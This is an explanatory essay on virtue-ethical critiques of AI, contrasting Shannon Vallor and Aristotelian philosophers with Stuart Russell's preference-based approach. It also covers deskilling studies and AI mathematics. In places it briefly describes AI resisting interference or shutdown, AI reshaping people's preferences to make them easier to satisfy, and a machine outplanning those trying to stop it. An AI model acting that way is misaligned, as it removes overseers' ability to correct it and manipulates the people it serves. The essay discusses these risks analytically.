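# Virtue ethicists on AI and human flourishing: Shannon Vallor and the Aristotelians

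## Virtue, flourishing and the case against satisfying preferences

Virtue ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that begins with character. Virtue ethicists judge a practice or an institution by what sort of people it makes and whether their lives go well as a whole. Those who write about artificial intelligence (AI) judge a system in the same way, by the people and communities it helps to form. The best known is the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) and *The AI Mirror* (2024). Others work directly from Aristotle, including Josiah Ober, a historian of Greek political thought at Stanford, and John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher at Oxford. They argue that AI should support good character and sound judgement, and that giving people what they prefer is the wrong goal for it. This puts them at odds with much of the research on AI safety, which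 takes preferences as its starting point.

### Aristotle's vocabulary

"Flourishing" translates *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for the goal of human life in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. It means living and doing well over a whole life. Flourishing is something a person does, so a pleasant state of mind is not enough. Aristotle thought it consists largely in virtuous activity. A virtue is a settled trait of character, such as honesty or courage, which a person acquires by practice and exercises for the right reasons. Someone who hands in a lost wallet only because a friend is looking does the honest thing but still lacks the virtue of honesty.

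The part about practice matters most for technology. In Book 2 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle argues that we have sight before we use it, but learn crafts such as building houses and playing the lyre by practising them. We acquire virtues the same way, becoming just by doing just actions and courageous by acting courageously. Practice can also make people worse, just as playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. So anything that changes what people repeatedly do may also change their character.

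Virtue also needs practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to judge well what to do in a particular situation, including which ends are worth pursuing. It concerns the good life in general, unlike a doctor's skill, which concerns only health. It requires knowledge of particulars. In Aristotle's example, a man who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less able to improve anyone's health than a man who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Learning particulars takes years of experience, so the young can excel at mathematics and still lack practical wisdom. Practical wisdom differs from cleverness, because a clever bad man may calculate correctly and get what he was after, yet have "got for himself a great evil".

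### The case for preferences

The rival view, called preference satisfaction, is that a person benefits, or an AI does its job, when the person gets what they prefer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this view an influential form for machines in *Human Compatible* (2019), and his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the book's three principles. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

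Russell objected to the habit of giving machines a fixed objective. Nobody can write down everything that matters, so a capable machine will pursue an incomplete objective at the expense of whatever the engineers left out, and it will have a reason to resist anyone who interferes. A machine that is uncertain about what its owner wants can have a reason to accept interference. Suppose a robot can take an action that is equally likely to be worth +6 or −4 to its owner. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and shutting down yields 0. If the robot waits, and the owner (who knows which it is) switches it off in the bad case, the average is 3, so the robot does best by letting the owner keep control of the switch.

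Preferences have other attractions. Designers can observe them, at least indirectly, in what people choose, say and write. A machine that serves them leaves each person the authority on their own life, which matters when a few companies build systems for people of every country and religion. Designers also need not pick a theory of the good. An engineer who wrote Aristotle's virtues into a machine would again be giving it a fixed objective, along with any mistakes in that objective. The switch argument raises a further problem for the Aristotelian, because it works only if the owner knows what the action is worth. If the machine aims at the owner's good and the owner may be wrong about it, the owner's decision carries less information and the machine has less reason to defer to it.

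Chat models brought a cruder version of this into daily use. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a long critique of the approach, describe the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers that a model has given to the same prompt. A second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. Underneath lies a formula for the probability that a person chooses option *c*:

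P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is the option's utility, a number for how good it is, E marks an expected value, and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the better option. At β = 1, they choose an answer that is better by one unit in about 73% of two-way comparisons. Developers use the formula in reverse to estimate scores from people's choices.

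Researchers often treat preference data as if it were human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences in place of values and 79% never defined values. The sample favours that result because it consists of papers up to 2024 that cite four influential works on learning from human feedback. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of raters, which was usually below a hundred. Those raters are not the user, so preference theorists can hardly claim that the practice leaves each user the authority on their own life. Tan and colleagues add that raters mostly judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as following the instructions, rather than report what they themselves want.

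### Ober and Tasioulas's objections

In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) treat Russell as an heir of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. They object that well-being is more than experience. Pleasure matters, but so do understanding, friendship and achievement, and a life can lack the last three and still feel fine. This is a good argument against measuring welfare by pleasure but a weak one against Russell, because people can prefer real friends to a pleasant illusion of having them, and a machine that served their preferences would have to treat the two differently.

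Preferences can also come from false beliefs, prejudice or oppression. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes malnourished women who did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy, because they had known no others. After a government programme reached them, they began protesting to the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The philosopher Jon Elster studied a related process in which, as *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* summarises it, a fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. If a machine had learned the women's preferences from their behaviour before the programme, satisfying those preferences would have done little to improve their conditions.

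The usual reply is to replace actual preferences with informed ones, which a person would have after learning the facts and thinking them over. This deals with ignorance, and it may deal with much of Nussbaum's case too, since the women presumably learned new things about their health. But somebody first had to judge that their health was worth a programme, and Nussbaum describes the programme as resting on an idea of good human functioning. Tan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution for another reason. Preferences also change through drift, deliberate commitment, or adjustment to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more facts will not settle which of them a machine should serve.

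Another objection is that goods are plural. Ober and Tasioulas hold that knowledge, friendship, pleasure and the rest have no common scale, so there is no single quantity to maximise. They contrast the life of a research scientist with that of a care worker. Someone torn between the two would usually stay torn if the scientist's salary went up by a few pounds. If the two lives were exactly equal in value, the raise would tip the balance. So neither life is better, and they are not equal either. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

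This argument is sound, but it counts against maximising more than against preferences. Tan and colleagues suggest building systems whose preferences have gaps, which drops the single scale but keeps the rest of the preference-based approach. The argument also raises a difficulty for Aristotelians. If a range of lives is acceptable, there must be some way to choose among them, and Ober and Tasioulas leave that choice to people and communities. Within the range, then, a person's preferences settle the matter, and the disagreement is about where the range ends.

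Their most vivid example, of Romans who enjoy watching lions eat Christians, raises the separate problem of how to add up preferences across people. Russell's essay lists this as an open question, along with how to treat the preferences of evil individuals. The charge that Russell "uncritically assumes" that morality consists in satisfying preferences is therefore too strong, although his essay leaves both questions unanswered.

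The last objection, from Ober and Tasioulas, is that people in AI use "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means, whatever the end, so that even a serial killer could count as flawlessly intelligent. Aristotle called that skill mere cleverness. But Russell's essay quotes the *Ethics* for the opposite view, that we deliberate "not about ends, but about means". According to Book 6, virtue makes a person aim at the right target and practical wisdom leads them to it. On a plain reading, then, a well-trained character supplies the ends, and reasoning does less than Ober and Tasioulas suggest. Their conclusion still holds, because if ends come from habit, a machine that takes a person's ends as given may be serving the results of bad habits, including habits it helped to form.

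### What Russell means by a preference

Russell means something far broader by "preference" than the passing want described in several of these objections. In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he called a request for coffee a "little local manifestation" of a person's overall preference structure, which also includes not emptying the bank account to get it. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, takes preferences in Russell's sense to range over complete future lives. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell argued that people do not want to become enfeebled, so a properly designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents do with a child. An Aristotelian would want very similar behavior from the machine.

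Preferences in this wide sense are harder to identify, though, because nobody can infer a preference over whole lives from a few choices. Tan and colleagues point to a result that behaviour alone cannot distinguish people who pursue their preferences from people who systematically thwart them, so the observer has to bring assumptions. A machine that serves preferences its owner has never voiced also has to interpret the owner's life. Wright, a Kantian, imagines a patient who refuses a painful treatment that would be good for them overall. The machine might conclude that the patient "really wants" the treatment, and then force or manipulate them into it. Preferences in the narrow sense are easy to observe and leave people in charge, but the Aristotelian objections apply directly to them. Preferences in the wide sense avoid most of those objections but lose much of these advantages.

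Even the wide sense leaves a gap. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Russell discussed E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which everyone is looked after and has almost nothing purposeful left to do, and called such a future a disaster. If its inhabitants were content, and would stay content however much they learned, an Aristotelian could still say that their lives were going badly. A preference theorist who wanted to say the same would have to appeal to someone else's preferences, presumably ours, and explain why ours outrank theirs. Russell's essay doesn't settle how to decide for people whose preferences change, or how to stop machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Neither problem is remote if Kanwal and Tran are right, in *Constructive Alignment*, that AI systems increasingly help shape what people value.

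### A student with a deadline

A student with a problem set due in the morning asks a chat model for the answer to the last question. At the weekend, the same student would sincerely say that they took the course to learn the subject. There may also be a good that neither wish includes, such as the patience to keep working on a hard problem, which the student has never valued because they have never had it.

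Tan and colleagues list maths homework, along with buying groceries, as a narrow case in which people readily trade off the values at stake. For homework, those values are correctness and length. This is right if only the finished homework matters, but if the homework is practice, the case is not narrow because the student's later abilities are at stake.

A system built to satisfy what the student wants tonight would give the answer, but Russell's machine would not have to. It would treat the request as partial evidence of the student's preferences and weigh it against signs that the student wants to learn. If still unsure, it might ask whether a hint would be enough. Satisfying the student's informed preferences would probably lead to the same result, since a student who could foresee the exam might well choose the hint. So far, the preference theorist and the Aristotelian would build nearly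 the same tutor.

They disagree about the student's patience. The preference theorist can say that a student who had lived both lives would prefer the patient one. That may be true, but this imagined student has already acquired patience and a taste for it. Another imagined student, ten years into an easier life, might be just as well informed and glad to have skipped the trouble. Choosing between their preferences requires a view about which student developed for the better, which is the judgement designers hoped to avoid by appealing to preferences.

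The Aristotelian has such a view, but it is hard to know when it applies. The student may be a nurse on night shifts who needs one credit in statistics and rightly saves their patience for the ward. On Aristotle's account, judging this requires knowledge of the particulars, and a chat model may have little information beyond the prompt.

### Three claims about AI and character

People who argue about such a tutor often fail to distinguish three claims. One is that technology shapes its users' character. Aristotle's account of habit makes this empirical claim plausible, but only evidence about users can establish it. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that no large-scale technology is value neutral, because each makes some outcomes more likely and others less so. That is a weaker claim, since a technology such as a new motorway can change which outcomes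 are likely without changing anyone's character.

The claim that designers should build AI to help people flourish is moral and political. A person could accept that chat models change their users and still hold that companies should not steer the change. Ober and Tasioulas want AI to serve flourishing, within a liberal politics that gives great weight to free choice. They ask for an "intelligent tool", an instrument that extends human capacities without systematically replacing human effort.

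Whether AI should have virtues is a question about its own dispositions, separate from whether it helps people flourish. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that it makes sense to ask whether an AI is compassionate, meaning how it would act across a wide variety of circumstances, but little sense to ask this about a car. A tutoring program that gives only hints may help a student flourish without having any virtues, while a scrupulously honest chat model that answers every question in full could leave the same student unable to work alone. Ober and Tasioulas can therefore call for AI that serves flourishing while doubting that a being without human nature could be attuned to human morality at all.

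## Vallor's argument that technology trains or weakens character

Vallor had the idea for *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) when smartphones and Facebook were new. Her students had begun to meet, talk and keep up friendships in different ways, and her own habits were changing too, as she recalled in a 2022 podcast for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. In the book, she asks how people can live well when technology keeps making the world harder to predict. She argues that they need to work together to cultivate a special kind of moral character.

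### From unpredictable technology to practical wisdom

Vallor starts from what she calls "acute technosocial opacity", people's inability to foresee how a new technology will affect their lives, especially when it combines with others. An engineer who put a camera in a phone in 2000 could hardly have foreseen how it would affect teenagers' friendships once the phone also connected to a social network.

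This is a problem for the two kinds of ethics that dominated writing on technology at the time. Consequentialists, who choose the act with the best results, need forecasts. People who start from rules or duties need some idea of the cases their rules will cover, and a rule about reading other people's letters is little help with a photograph that software has labelled with everyone's name. Vallor argues that practical wisdom still helps. It is the ability to notice what is at stake in an unfamiliar situation and judge it well, and people acquire it only by practice. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews highlights the other half of her argument, that technology also changes the activities in which people practise, so it can make virtue both more necessary and harder to acquire.

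The weak step in the argument is from opacity to wisdom. Practical wisdom takes long experience, which nobody has of a new technology, so a wise grandmother may be the person in her family least able to judge a social network. But Vallor does not promise that the wise will foresee more. In a passage quoted in Raicu's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* (2016), she offers a strategy for coping with opacity, which she says is not a solution, and compares the virtues to a blind man's cane. A cane finds what is just ahead, which suggests that good judgement helps people notice harm early and change course. This claim is more modest than a promise of foresight, and more plausible. Rules are not enough, but the claim leaves room for useful ones that need no forecast, such as a duty to try a product on a few users before releasing it to everyone.

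They can also fall short where the technology is old. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who was in a sniper team in Afghanistan in 2004. A girl of five or six came along the trail with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. The laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody in the team suggested shooting her.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, apply similar reasoning to machine-learning systems whose workings their users cannot follow. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss a reason not to attack, so they want its users to have well-developed character and judgement as well as a minimum of technical knowledge. Vallor uses "opacity" to describe a society's future rather than a machine's workings,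 but both arguments rely on people who can notice what a rule has left out.

### What Vallor takes from three traditions

Technology affects people everywhere, so Vallor did not want to build on Greek ethics alone. She compared Aristotle with the Confucian and Buddhist traditions to find what she calls "conceptual resonances", ideas similar enough for people from different traditions to discuss them. Vallor (2017), in *Technology and the Virtues: a Response to My Critics*, explains what each tradition contributes. Aristotle provides the account of habit, but he says little about the ethics of family life, and Vallor calls him "damnably inattentive" to suffering and vulnerability.

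Confucians put the family at the centre. They also practise *li*, or ritual, which *Rituals and Machines* (Wong 2019) describes as covering everything from receiving guests to posture. Ritual guides how people treat a particular person, in a particular role, on a particular occasion, and performing it well requires some improvisation. Vallor takes from it the idea that a moral habit can be stable without becoming rigid. She takes from Buddhism the training of attention, especially to suffering, and the effort to see one's own situation as part of a larger whole.

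The philosopher Emily McRae asked whether the Buddhist material was only an ornament on an Aristotelian project. Another critic, Howard Curzer, could not find in Aristotle the idea that people should extend their moral concern to a wider circle. Vallor admitted that the idea is obscure in Aristotle and added that, if it is missing, "so much the worse for Aristotle". At least one important part of her account therefore depends on the other two traditions, Confucianism and Buddhism, which helps to answer McRae's question.

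That account has seven elements of moral self-cultivation. Suppose a man's mother moves in with him after a stroke. He becomes patient by being patient at mealtimes, although he finds it hard at first (*moral habituation*). He understands that, as her son, he owes her things that a hired nurse would not (*relational understanding*). At night he thinks about how he snapped at her (*reflective self-examination*), and he decides to become more patient (*intentional self-direction of moral development*). He learns to notice when she is quiet from shame rather than tiredness (*moral attention*). He works out whether to help with her buttons or wait (*prudential judgement*). In time he also starts to care about the wellbeing of the paid helper who relieves him (*appropriate extension of moral concern*).

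### Twelve virtues for the whole world

These practices are supposed to produce the twelve technomoral virtues: care, civility, courage, empathy, flexibility, honesty, humility, justice, magnanimity, perspective, self-control and technomoral wisdom. Vallor presents them as old traits that people have to adapt to new conditions.

Courage, for example, becomes "intelligent fear and hope" about the dangers and opportunities of emerging technology. Someone who dismisses every warning lacks it, as does someone who panics at every product launch. Vallor thinks self-control matters more when a phone offers games, pornography, news and work at any hour. Ideally, a person with self-control not only resists temptation but comes to want better things for their own sake. This view conflicts directly with preference satisfaction, because a machine that gives people what they want starts from their existing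 desires, which self-control teaches them to revise. Technomoral wisdom unites the other virtues in judgement and action.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Vallor's list of virtues loose. Honesty and courage each concern particular goods and dangers, but an Aristotelian could say that flexibility and perspective are features of every virtue. The reviewer also suggests additions, including discretion about what to share, and resolve, which is the ability to keep one's moral outlook among people with very different ones. But someone who is supposed to be both flexible and resolute still has to decide whether to give way, and the list alone does not settle that. Vallor could answer that practical wisdom settles it, as it does for Aristotle, but then the list serves mainly as a reminder of what to consider. The content of the virtues is also thin, and Vallor herself writes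 that people have "never been less certain what honesty as a virtue looks like".

Vallor wanted these virtues to support a global ethic, since no country can deal with climate change or new pathogens alone. The reviewer thinks agreement on such an ethic is too remote a goal. Movements from Augustine's City of God to Marxist internationalism have tried for centuries to unite the world around shared moral principles, and none has succeeded. An ethic based on virtue is especially hard to spread because people learn virtue from exemplars their community trusts, and industrial society has been breaking up such communities for generations. A global ethic may even cause conflict where it clashes with local cultures.

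Vallor replies that she never expected one best way to live. She compares her hope to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share civic virtues and keep their own customs. In the Carnegie Council podcast she said that no single ethical framework could be meaningful to all humans, but that traditions have the practices of self-cultivation in common. This answers the objection by narrowing her project, since a Confucian and a Buddhist can both examine their consciences every evening and still disagree about editing the genes of embryos. The reviewer suggests a shared vocabulary in which such people could argue, and the seven elements probably cannot support much more than that.

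### Moral deskilling

Vallor's work applies most directly to AI in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), a paper on how people lose moral skills. Vallor borrows the idea from the sociology of work. In the twentieth century, automation made much of what machinists and artisans knew economically worthless, while engineers and office workers acquired new skills. Vallor argues that something similar can happen to moral skills. People acquire them through repetition and feedback in particular practices, and they stop learning if a technology replaces the practice or cuts off the feedback. Wong discusses an everyday worry of this kind, that children may grow rude if voice assistants obey them however they ask.

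A moral skill is the know-how that virtue requires, which Vallor describes as a "scaffold or stable grafting site" on which virtue may or may not grow. Virtue also requires the right motive and reliability. A con artist, for example, can be very good at reading other people's feelings without having any empathy in the moral sense. Losing a moral skill therefore does not immediately make someone a bad person, but it takes away something that good people need. Vallor also allows for upskilling, in which technology gives people more or better moral practice. She thought the possibilities for this were rich but mostly unrealised, because neither markets nor culture encouraged them.

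One of Vallor's cases is war. She had already warned in *The Future of Military Virtue* that autonomous weapons might morally deskill soldiers. In the 2015 paper, she asks what wisdom a human could bring to supervising such weapons if nobody learned to exercise judgment in battle any more.

Hovd objects that moral skill carries over from the rest of life. Vallor's own example of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing civilians during the 1968 My Lai massacre, in which the troops murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in Georgia, in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around it, and to his years in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. If his courage came from these, a supervisor who had never seen combat might have it too.

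One biography cannot show how much each influence mattered, and Thompson did have military experience. The objection is still a good one against worries about a single specialised machine, but it is weaker against chat models, which people may use for schoolwork, office work and marriage advice. When people use one technology for so many activities, they have fewer left in which to learn the skill without it.

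Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from a change in what institutions can do. Wong similarly objects that an approach based on individual skill blames people for choosing the wrong gadgets, and proposes shared rituals for dealing with machines. Vallor has moved in their direction. In the podcast she said that ethics had focused too much on individual character and needed an account of collective decisions.

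### Robots that care for people

Vallor wrote several times about robots that look after the old, the sick and the disabled. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she argued that philosophers had neglected what caring does for the carer. Her 2015 paper, as Wong summarises it, treats care as a set of skills, including conversation, touch and empathy. Nurses and relatives become good at these only through experience with the people they look after.

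Suppose the man whose mother had a stroke buys a robot that keeps her company and calms her when she is confused. The robot never gets tired, and after a few months it comforts her better than he does. He spends less time with her, so he stops learning to tell whether she is ashamed or tired. The worse he gets at comforting her, the more sensible it seems to leave it to the robot. When a friend falls ill years later, he doesn't know how to comfort him.

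Now suppose he buys a different robot, which lifts his mother out of bed and turns her during the night. Without it he would be up several times a night and short-tempered by breakfast. Bad habits also come from practice, and an exhausted carer is often impatient. With the robot's help, he still does all the talking with her himself, and he is rested enough to do it. Vallor supports robots of this kind, which relieve carers of overwhelming tasks so that they can attend to the person.

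Much therefore depends on which tasks the robot takes over and how people use the time it frees. The son may spend that time talking to his mother, or he may take on more hours at work. A nursing home may use it to cut staff. Curzer expects robots will probably improve human caring. Vallor calls this "a real and welcome possibility" but says it will depend on the virtues of the people who design, use and regulate the machines.

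The mother's interests complicate the argument. If the companion robot comforts her better, keeping it from her so that her son can practise caring would use her illness to train him. The 2011 paper recommends only that people weigh the carer's good alongside the patient's. That seems right, but it means that deskilling can count against a robot without settling whether to use it.

### What researchers have measured

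The best evidence that AI can weaken people by taking away practice comes from experiments on arithmetic and reading. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant. In the first two, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The assistant, GPT-5, already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading questions, five with the assistant and three without. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

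| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI (AI group / controls) | Skipped without AI (AI group / controls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3: reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment may partly reflect who was excluded. The researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions to begin with than the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone first took without help. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference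 in skipping was small enough to be chance. The reading experiment also had a pretest and showed clear differences on both measures, but in a much smaller group.

In the second experiment, people who used the assistant mainly for answers did worst afterwards, with 65% correct. Those who asked for hints or clarifications got 76%, about the same as the controls' 77%. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all got 89%, well above the controls, though neither group had taken any help from it. They were probably keener or better at fractions from the start, and the people who asked for hints may have been too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison need not be causal.

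They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, and that people who never struggle alone do not find out what they can do. Neither explanation is established. Skipping may also have been reasonable, since it saved time and carried no penalty. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the final questions came immediately after participants lost access to the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over years of use.

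These experiments don't measure moral character. Three questions at the end of one session can't reveal a settled trait or a person's reasons for acting, and participants had no one else present to treat well or badly. Persistence can also serve bad ends, such as burglary. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem in a study that paid about three dollars may still sit up all night with a sick child. The experiments support Vallor's general claim that people can get worse at something when a machine does it for them. To test the moral version, researchers would have to do something like randomly assigning care robots to some families, following them for a year, and asking the patients how their relatives treated them.

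There is still little research on AI's effects, even its non-moral ones. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) gathered 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of those concerned AI. Most of the 21 relied on self-reports, and they studied topics such as critical thinking and creativity, mainly in students and other adults. The review covered only harms and did not grade the quality of the studies, so it cannot show whether AI does more harm than good. Vallor, Wong and Hovd argue about moral deskilling from cases and from theories of how people acquire virtue, but do not measure it.

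### Has technology always done this?

Long before computers, the move from farms to factories split up families and changed what people needed diligence and courage for. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that human virtues have always been "technomoral" and that Vallor sometimes exaggerates what is new. Earlier alarms about digital media also give some reason for calm. Žnidarič and colleagues looked for harm, but they cite large reviews that often found only a trivial overall effect on cognitive performance.

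In a 2016 talk that Raicu reported, Vallor said that the ways people use technology have always shaped their opportunities for moral life. But that influence can be harmful, and the factories damaged some of the communities in which people had learned the virtues. The speed of change may be new. Habits take years to form, and Vallor suggests that there may be a limit to how fast they can change and still be habits. If so, no amount of self-cultivation will be enough, and governments and companies, more than individuals, will need to slow down or redirect innovation.

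Vallor (2017) also argues, in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, that when machines replaced one kind of skilled work in the past, they eventually opened up other, richer kinds in which people could develop new expertise. She warns that present technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern, because employers will increasingly find machine expertise, or something that looks like it, a cheap and attractive substitute for human wisdom.

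## Whether an AI can itself be wise

Vallor argues in *The AI Mirror* (2024) that today's AI systems only sound wise. If she is right, moral deskilling deprives people of something that these systems do not replace. Others hold that a sufficiently powerful AI should have something like virtue. Vallor defended a version of that view in 2020, and at least one company now trains its models with virtue in mind.

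### A mirror that faces backwards

Vallor compares machine learning systems trained on data about people to mirrors. These systems include language models and programs that help to decide who gets a job or parole. A mirror can show a face without having one, and a language model can produce sentences like those of a thoughtful person without having lived through anything or caring whether the sentences are true. Hudson (2025) reports in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror* that Vallor also thinks the mirror distorts, because the data heavily overrepresent English and young, white men in the northern hemisphere.

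Vallor adds that AI is "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past", a line quoted in Smith and Bakiner's (2025) review, also called *The AI Mirror*. For example, a program that learns from a firm's old hiring decisions will tend to favour people like those the firm already employs. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this Vallor's most original claim. People can imagine a future unlike their past, and Vallor fears they will stop trying if they mistake a machine's extrapolations for everything that is possible.

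A mirror can still be useful. Smith and Bakiner point out that the Romans pictured practical wisdom as a woman, Prudentia, who holds a mirror to examine herself and learn from the past. Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, wishes Vallor had said more about this. Memoirs and rituals also help people see themselves, and AI may reveal things that memoirs and rituals miss. A doctor might learn from a model of her own records that she gives some groups of patients less pain relief than others, but the wisdom would be in how she responded.

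### New theorems

A mathematical result from 2026 counts against the claim that AI only reflects the past. In December, Anthropic, the company that makes the chat model Claude, released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal Claude model. The problem concerns operators, which are linear rules for moving the points of a space. In a complex space of two or more (but finitely many) dimensions, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space similarly maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the origin alone, into itself. The model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. The website Go Check Yourself, in *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), rebuilt the formal proof, ran it through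 three independent checkers and confirmed that it answers the original question.

Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so the model had something to build on, but it could not have copied this one because nobody had found it. There were other successes too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 out of 372, for the results that OpenAI published in October after giving a model about 4,000 problems.

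Some apparent discoveries were reflections of earlier work. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), 14 of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős were already in earlier papers. A better defence of Vallor is that even the new proofs recombine old ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a personal favourite trick, a construction from ergodic theory, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative", and recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If recombination merely conserves the past, then so does much of human mathematics. Ober and Tasioulas wrote in 2024 that AI "is not inherently creative", and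 that now looks wrong too.

New moral ideas can also come from old ones. Campaigners against slavery drew on the centuries-old belief that all people are equal before God, so a machine trained on the past might also propose a new moral idea. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of something nobody believed, but no program can check in the same way whether an act was kind, and the people who rate a model's moral answers bring the opinions of their own time. Training may therefore keep a model closer to received opinion in ethics than in mathematics, and this part of Vallor's claim still holds.

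The theorems also don't show whether the model has experience or cares about anything, and they aren't evidence of practical wisdom, which Aristotle's young mathematicians also lacked. In OpenAI's October project, people chose the problems and the model found the solutions. This is what Aristotle called cleverness about means, though on a scale he could not have imagined. What to do with the results is a separate question. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the "clever new ideas" in them to lead to all sorts of new things once people understand them. He therefore wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the enterprise (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*), which is a value judgement that no proof could establish.

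### The dispute over "superhuman"

Vallor raised a similar distinction with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. Both spoke at a machine-learning conference in September 2023. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls challenging the word "superhuman" in her keynote and then hearing Bengio use it often. She asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She agreed with him that unreliable AI is dangerous in defence and critical infrastructure, but objected that the word hides what people value about being human.

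Much of this dispute is about the meaning of "superhuman". When djbinder calls AI "superhuman" at solving open problems, the claim is about a task, and it is now plainly true. It does not imply that the machine is more than a human being, and Vallor is right to object when people infer the second claim from the first. But Bengio's warning depends only on the claim about tasks, because a machine that can outplan the people trying to stop it is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. So it is odd that Vallor, as Smith and Bakiner report, calls the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intellect in every area, "negligible" in her book.

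Vallor also says that an AI tool is "dark inside". Ford (2026) reports in *What should AI be to us?* that Pope Leo XIV agrees with her. Researchers are less sure. Some recent studies suggest that language models have "access consciousness", meaning that a model can access a thought and use it. Access consciousness is not feeling, so the studies do not refute Vallor, but they make it harder to be as certain as she is.

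Another of Vallor's arguments does not depend on feeling. She borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars the idea of a "space of reasons", which speakers occupy if they can justify what they say. She thinks AI cannot enter it because its workings are opaque. Hudson answers that language models seem able to justify what they say. He also cites ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that made people feel heard. This is a poor example, because ELIZA followed simple scripts, and Vallor thinks the feeling of being understood is exactly what misleads people. His point about justification is better, because opacity alone can't exclude a speaker when nobody can report what their own neurons are doing. It matters more whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer, and whether a good objection would change that answer.

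Story doubts that people will stay confused about such things for long. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in faked photographs of fairies, and people have since learned what a photograph can prove. AI may confuse people for longer, though, because unlike a photograph, it can reply to them.

### Tools and slaves

Ober and Tasioulas draw on Aristotle to reach a conclusion close to Vallor's. They think current AI lacks practical wisdom, because it cannot question the goals it is given, and that at best it simulates virtue. They quote an example from Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson, in which a soldier who defuses a bomb has courage but a robot that does the same does not, because it feels no pain and does not fear death. The example works well for courage, which is a way of handling fear, but less well for practical wisdom, since it isn't obvious that someone must be able to die to see that a goal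 is bad.

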